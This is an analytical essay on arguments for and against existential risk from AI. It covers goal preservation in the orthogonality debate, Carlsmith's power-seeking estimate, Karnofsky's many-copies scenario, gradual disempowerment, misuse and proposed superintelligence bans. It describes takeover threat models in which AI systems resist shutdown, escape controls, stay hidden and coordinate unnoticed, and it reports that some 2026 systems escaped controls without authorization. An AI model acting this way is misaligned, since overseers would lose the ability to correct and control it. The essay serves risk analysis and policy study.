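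Instrumental intelligence has the opposite problem. AlphaGo is superhuman at reaching its goal, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the Go board. A dangerous version would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to step back from a task as part of general intelligence. It seems arbitrary to them to suppose that a machine could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances at Go, but could never work out that some things matter more than Go.

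In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether it should stop making paperclips. But to decide, it would need a standard for comparing goals, and its existing standard is the number of paperclips. It would expect fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them, so it would keep its goal.

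Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopted the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promised to preserve a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The machine would then change its goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

On this view, the distinction isn't arbitrary. The fact that a machine can't win at Go when it is switched off is relevant to how it can reach its goal. The claim that some things matter more than Go would change its behaviour only if it already cared about those things, or if moral truth could motivate it regardless of what it cared about.

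Häggström concedes that his reply fails if this last possibility is real. It would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that discovers them will act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but he thinks we should give it some probability, which would lower the risk without removing it. For example, if the risk would otherwise be 10%, and there is a 30% chance that moral truth would stop a machine from harming us, the risk falls to 7%.

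A machine that acted on moral truth might not be safe for us, either. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. If it does, such a machine might replace us with matter arranged to feel more pleasure than human brains can.

Häggström answers the charge that the argument is invalid by pointing out that a machine can understand its wider situation without adopting our values. But he admits that his reply is partly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which real systems may not have. He mentions the researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that an AI's goals might change over time and settle into one of several stable states, in which case developers would have to start the system near a good one.

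Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that this would be due to superintelligence, so their objection, even if correct, does not rule out catastrophic risk from AI.

### Planning and a few powerful abilities

Joe Carlsmith, who also made the estimate of the brain's computation, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* without relying on superintelligence. His argument concerns systems with three properties:

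- They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research, persuasion or military strategy.
- They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives.
- They have *strategic awareness*, which means that their plans take account of what they could gain by acquiring or keeping power over people.

Such a system could be worse than a child at many other things. Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

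1. By 2070, people are able to build such systems at an affordable cost (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the faulty systems seek power over people in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
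6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The individual numbers are judgements, but separating them lets us work out how an objection could change the total. If a resource limit halved the chance that people could afford such systems by 2070, the total would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. The calculation stops at 2070, so part of that reduction would be risk that is only delayed.

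The objection from scale hardly affects Carlsmith's argument, because he lists the abilities he means. The ceiling objection affects it only if people are already close to the best possible performance at those tasks. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), AI systems from several companies escaped controls or entered outside computers without authorization that year, although none of them was superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

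### Many copies of a human-level mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. Because training a model takes far more computation than running it, he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If the copies worked together against us, they would be like a hostile country whose population could grow as fast as someone could supply computers.

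His estimate depends on very large training runs. If training takes 10^30 FLOP and each copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second, the same computation would run about 300 million copies for a year. A resource limit might keep training runs far below that size. Suppose the largest computer anyone can afford performs 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and that someone nevertheless manages to build a human-level mind:

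1. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the computer performs 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
2. If one mind needs 10^15 FLOP per second, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, the computer can run about 64,000 minds at human speed.
3. The copies don't sleep. If they worked 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would do as much work as about 270,000 full-time employees.

The number of minds changes in proportion to the estimate for each one.

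| FLOP per second for one mind | Minds running at once | Equivalent full-time employees |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6.4 million | 27 million |
| 10^14 | 640,000 | 2.7 million |
| 10^15 | 64,000 | 270,000 |
| 10^16 | 6,400 | 27,000 |
| 10^17 | 640 | 2,700 |

The same computer could run as many minds as a large country has workers, or only as many as a medium-sized company has, depending on a figure that nobody has measured. The calculation also assumes that the computer is as efficient at running minds as at training them. If the chips spent most of their time waiting for data from memory, every number in the table would be smaller.

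But a limit on the largest training run doesn't limit the total number of chips. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly one brain's worth by Carlsmith's estimate. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter, equivalent to two million H100s, could in theory run two million minds. Those chips went to different customers, who would probably run different models on them.

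Karnofsky's argument depends on more than the number of copies, since many companies employ more than 64,000 people and pose no threat to humanity. The copies would also have to share a harmful goal, coordinate without anyone noticing, and secure computers that people can't switch off. Identical copies might find it easier than people do to agree on a goal, but they would also share weaknesses. If investigators found a way to detect or trick one copy, it would probably work on all of them, just as a single trick let an amateur beat top Go programs repeatedly.

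The ceiling objection has no effect here, because no copy has to be better than a person. The objection from scale has a modest effect, because a system with uneven abilities isn't a complete substitute for a person, and making 64,000 copies of it doesn't supply the abilities it lacks.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to carry it on. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each change could be voluntary and profitable. The effects could also reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers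 could use their wealth to influence governments that no longer need those workers' taxes.

This argument doesn't require machines to be more capable than people. If a person does a job for $30 an hour and a machine does it equally well for $3, an employer has a reason to use the machine. The ceiling objection therefore doesn't affect the argument. Neither does the objection from scale, because employers compare people with machines one task at a time. Resource limits would delay the replacement of people for as long as the machine cost more than the person.

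The weaker part of the argument is political. People could keep their votes, own shares in AI companies or pass laws that reserve certain decisions for humans. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most control. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protections would last once people lost the economic importance that helped maintain them. Finding out how intelligent a machine can be would not settle this disagreement.

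### Misuse by people

When people use AI to cause harm, the goals are theirs, so it doesn't matter whether the system has its own. Common Dreams argues that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to threaten democracy, since existing systems can carry out mass surveillance, manipulate opinion and automate warfare.

The *Persuasion* article responds to concerns about engineered viruses by arguing that the danger exists without AI, and that the same AI could help to develop vaccines, perhaps even a universal one. But a virus can spread around the world in weeks, while a vaccine that an AI designed in a day would still need trials, factories and people willing to take it. Attackers, however, need laboratories and practical skill, and a good defence can be ready before an attack. The balance between attack and defence depends more on these bottlenecks than on how intelligent the AI is.

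Expert-level advice on one dangerous subject may be enough for serious misuse, so the objections from scale and from the ceiling do not remove this risk. A resource limit offers little protection, because falling costs would eventually let a small group afford a system that only a government can afford today.

### Why uneven ability can protect us or mislead us

A takeover would require many different steps. A system might have to escape its developers' controls, find computers to run on, earn money, stay hidden and defeat attempts to shut it down. Suppose there are six steps, and the system has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of five steps but only a 10% chance of staying hidden. If the chances are independent, its overall chance of success is less than 8%. People would then probably learn about the danger from a failed attempt.

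But a single weakness protects us only while the system can't get help with it. If it could pay people or use other programs to help it stay hidden, and this raised its chance of success at that step to 80%, its overall chance would be about 62%.

Uneven ability can also make a dangerous system look harmless. Suppose we test a system in ten domains where a typical person scores 50. It scores 95 in virus design and 30 in each of the other nine, for an average of 36.5. A general test would place it below a typical person, even though it was far better in the domain that mattered most. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls such machines "savant" systems, a term that Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss.

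Schneider also argues that AI could become superintelligent without first resembling a normal person. A system could roughly match people overall but have strengths and weaknesses that no person has. If she is right, we shouldn't wait for AI to seem human before we look for dangerous abilities. Testers need to check for each of those abilities separately, because we can't infer much about them from a high average or a foolish mistake.

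### How views of intelligence go with views of risk

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers often disagree about risk because they disagree about what intelligence is. Realists think intelligence is a single, universal capacity that we can measure in any system, while pluralists think it is many capacities, each tied to a particular context, with no common measure.

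The two groups can look at the same results and draw opposite conclusions. When larger models do better on many tests, realists see progress towards general intelligence. Pluralists see better pattern matching on tests that people happened to choose. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, this leads them to rank risks differently:

| | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Superintelligence that escapes control | Harms in particular areas, such as biased criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation |
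| Preferred safety research | Principles that work for any system | Methods for each setting, such as healthcare or driving |
| Preferred rules | Limits based on general capability, with international coordination | Rules for each use, with more democratic participation |

Oldenburg and colleagues based this description on published research rather than a survey, so we don't know how many researchers fit it. They describe a spectrum and cite work that takes both superintelligence and present harms seriously.

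Views about whether intelligence has a single scale also don't logically determine views about risk. A pluralist can believe that machines will overtake people in every domain separately, or that millions of copies of an uneven system would be dangerous. A realist who thinks people are already near the top of the scale has little reason to fear superintelligence. Someone who rejects a single scale therefore still has to examine each risk argument.

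Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralists face their own difficulty, since it is hard to say when a machine has become dangerous if we can't compare it with people in terms that make sense to us. They suggest that pluralists look at other properties, such as how much danger a system poses to other agents. Regulators can examine that danger without deciding what intelligence is.

### Rules against something that nobody can measure

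The lack of a non-arbitrary scale of intelligence doesn't rule out a ban on superintelligence, because a rule can be enforceable without a natural boundary. Nothing special happens at exactly 70 miles an hour, but police can enforce a limit there because they can measure speed. The difficulty is that a ban needs a line that developers and inspectors can check, preferably before anyone has built the system.

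Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most direct attempt, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3, 2026. Their definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sanders' office, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the later version, published by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains".

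This change matters because a machine exactly as capable as a typical person would meet the early definition but not the later one. Neither summary specifies whether "human" means a typical person or an expert, or who chooses the domains. "Most" could also mean as few as 51 of 100 domains, far fewer than Bostrom's "virtually all".

The bill's penalties of up to 20 years in prison make its vagueness more serious. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits. A developer whose system outperformed people in about half of all domains, depending on how someone counted them, wouldn't know whether the system was legal.

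Both versions also ban any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general ability. This avoids having to compare minds and is closer to what the bill's supporters fear. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so inspectors would have to test for smaller abilities and judge what the system could do with them combined.

The bill does name some of these abilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Testers can look for each ability without an overall score. The ban would still need a threshold for each one, because any chatbot that can write a plausible lie has some capacity to deceive.

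According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans to a new federal department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing the system to the public. These requirements are probably the most enforceable part of the bill. The department could refuse approval without proving that a system was superintelligent, and a company that skipped the process would have broken a clear rule. The drawback is that officials would have wide discretion over a concept with no agreed definition.

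Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors introduced it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the November elections, Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pass such a ban, Common Dreams reports.

Other proposals rely on things that are easier to check:

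- *Testing before release.* In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval. As Reason (2025) explains, the department would also assess whether such systems could reach superintelligence. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty for deploying a system without complying as at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence is something for the department to study under this bill, while the legal duty is simply to take part in the tests.
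- *Computation used in training.* The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies can estimate this figure before they begin.
- *Data centres.* A Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes protections against the dangers of AI. Inspectors can find and count buildings.

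Each substitute measures something other than danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years, well under the EU's threshold. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the rules would then cover more and more harmless models. A moratorium on new data centres would still allow existing ones to run many copies of a capable model, and it would hold back medical research and other useful work.

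A regulator could combine these measures, using computation to decide which models to examine and tests of dangerous abilities to decide which to allow. This would catch some of the systems that concern Carlsmith and some that would be useful to terrorists, whether or not anyone called them superintelligent. It would do little about gradual disempowerment, because a machine that passed every safety test could still replace people at work.

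### The objections and the risk arguments compared

The table gives each objection's main effect, assuming the objection is at least partly correct. The last row covers Müller and Cannon's challenge, which matters most if great intelligence would lead a machine to adopt moral goals.

| Objection | Large general lead (Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares) | Planning and a few powerful abilities (Carlsmith) | Many human-level copies (Karnofsky) | Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Misuse |
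|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has no single scale | Weakens: strength in some abilities doesn't guarantee the others a takeover needs | Leaves standing: it names the abilities it needs | Weakens: all the copies would lack the same abilities | Leaves standing: employers compare people and machines task by task | Leaves standing: one dangerous ability may be enough |
| Resources will run short | Delays: the system arrives later, and rivals can stay closer to the leader | Delays: the necessary abilities may cost too much for some time | Weakens: fewer copies can run, especially if each mind needs a lot of computation | Delays: people keep their roles while machines cost more | Leaves standing: some harmful uses are already affordable |
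| People are near the ceiling | Weakens: a small lead may not overcome all opposition | Leaves standing: people have room above them in some tasks that bring power | Leaves standing: no copy has to exceed a person | Leaves standing: a machine only has to be as good and cheaper | Leaves standing: expert-level help is enough |
| "Intelligence" has two senses | Weakens: a machine that adopted moral goals might not harm us | Weakens: the same moral insight might stop it from seeking power | Weakens: the copies might reject a harmful goal, though human-level reflection often fails to prevent harm | Leaves standing: no machine needs a harmful goal | Leaves standing: the harmful goal belongs to a person |
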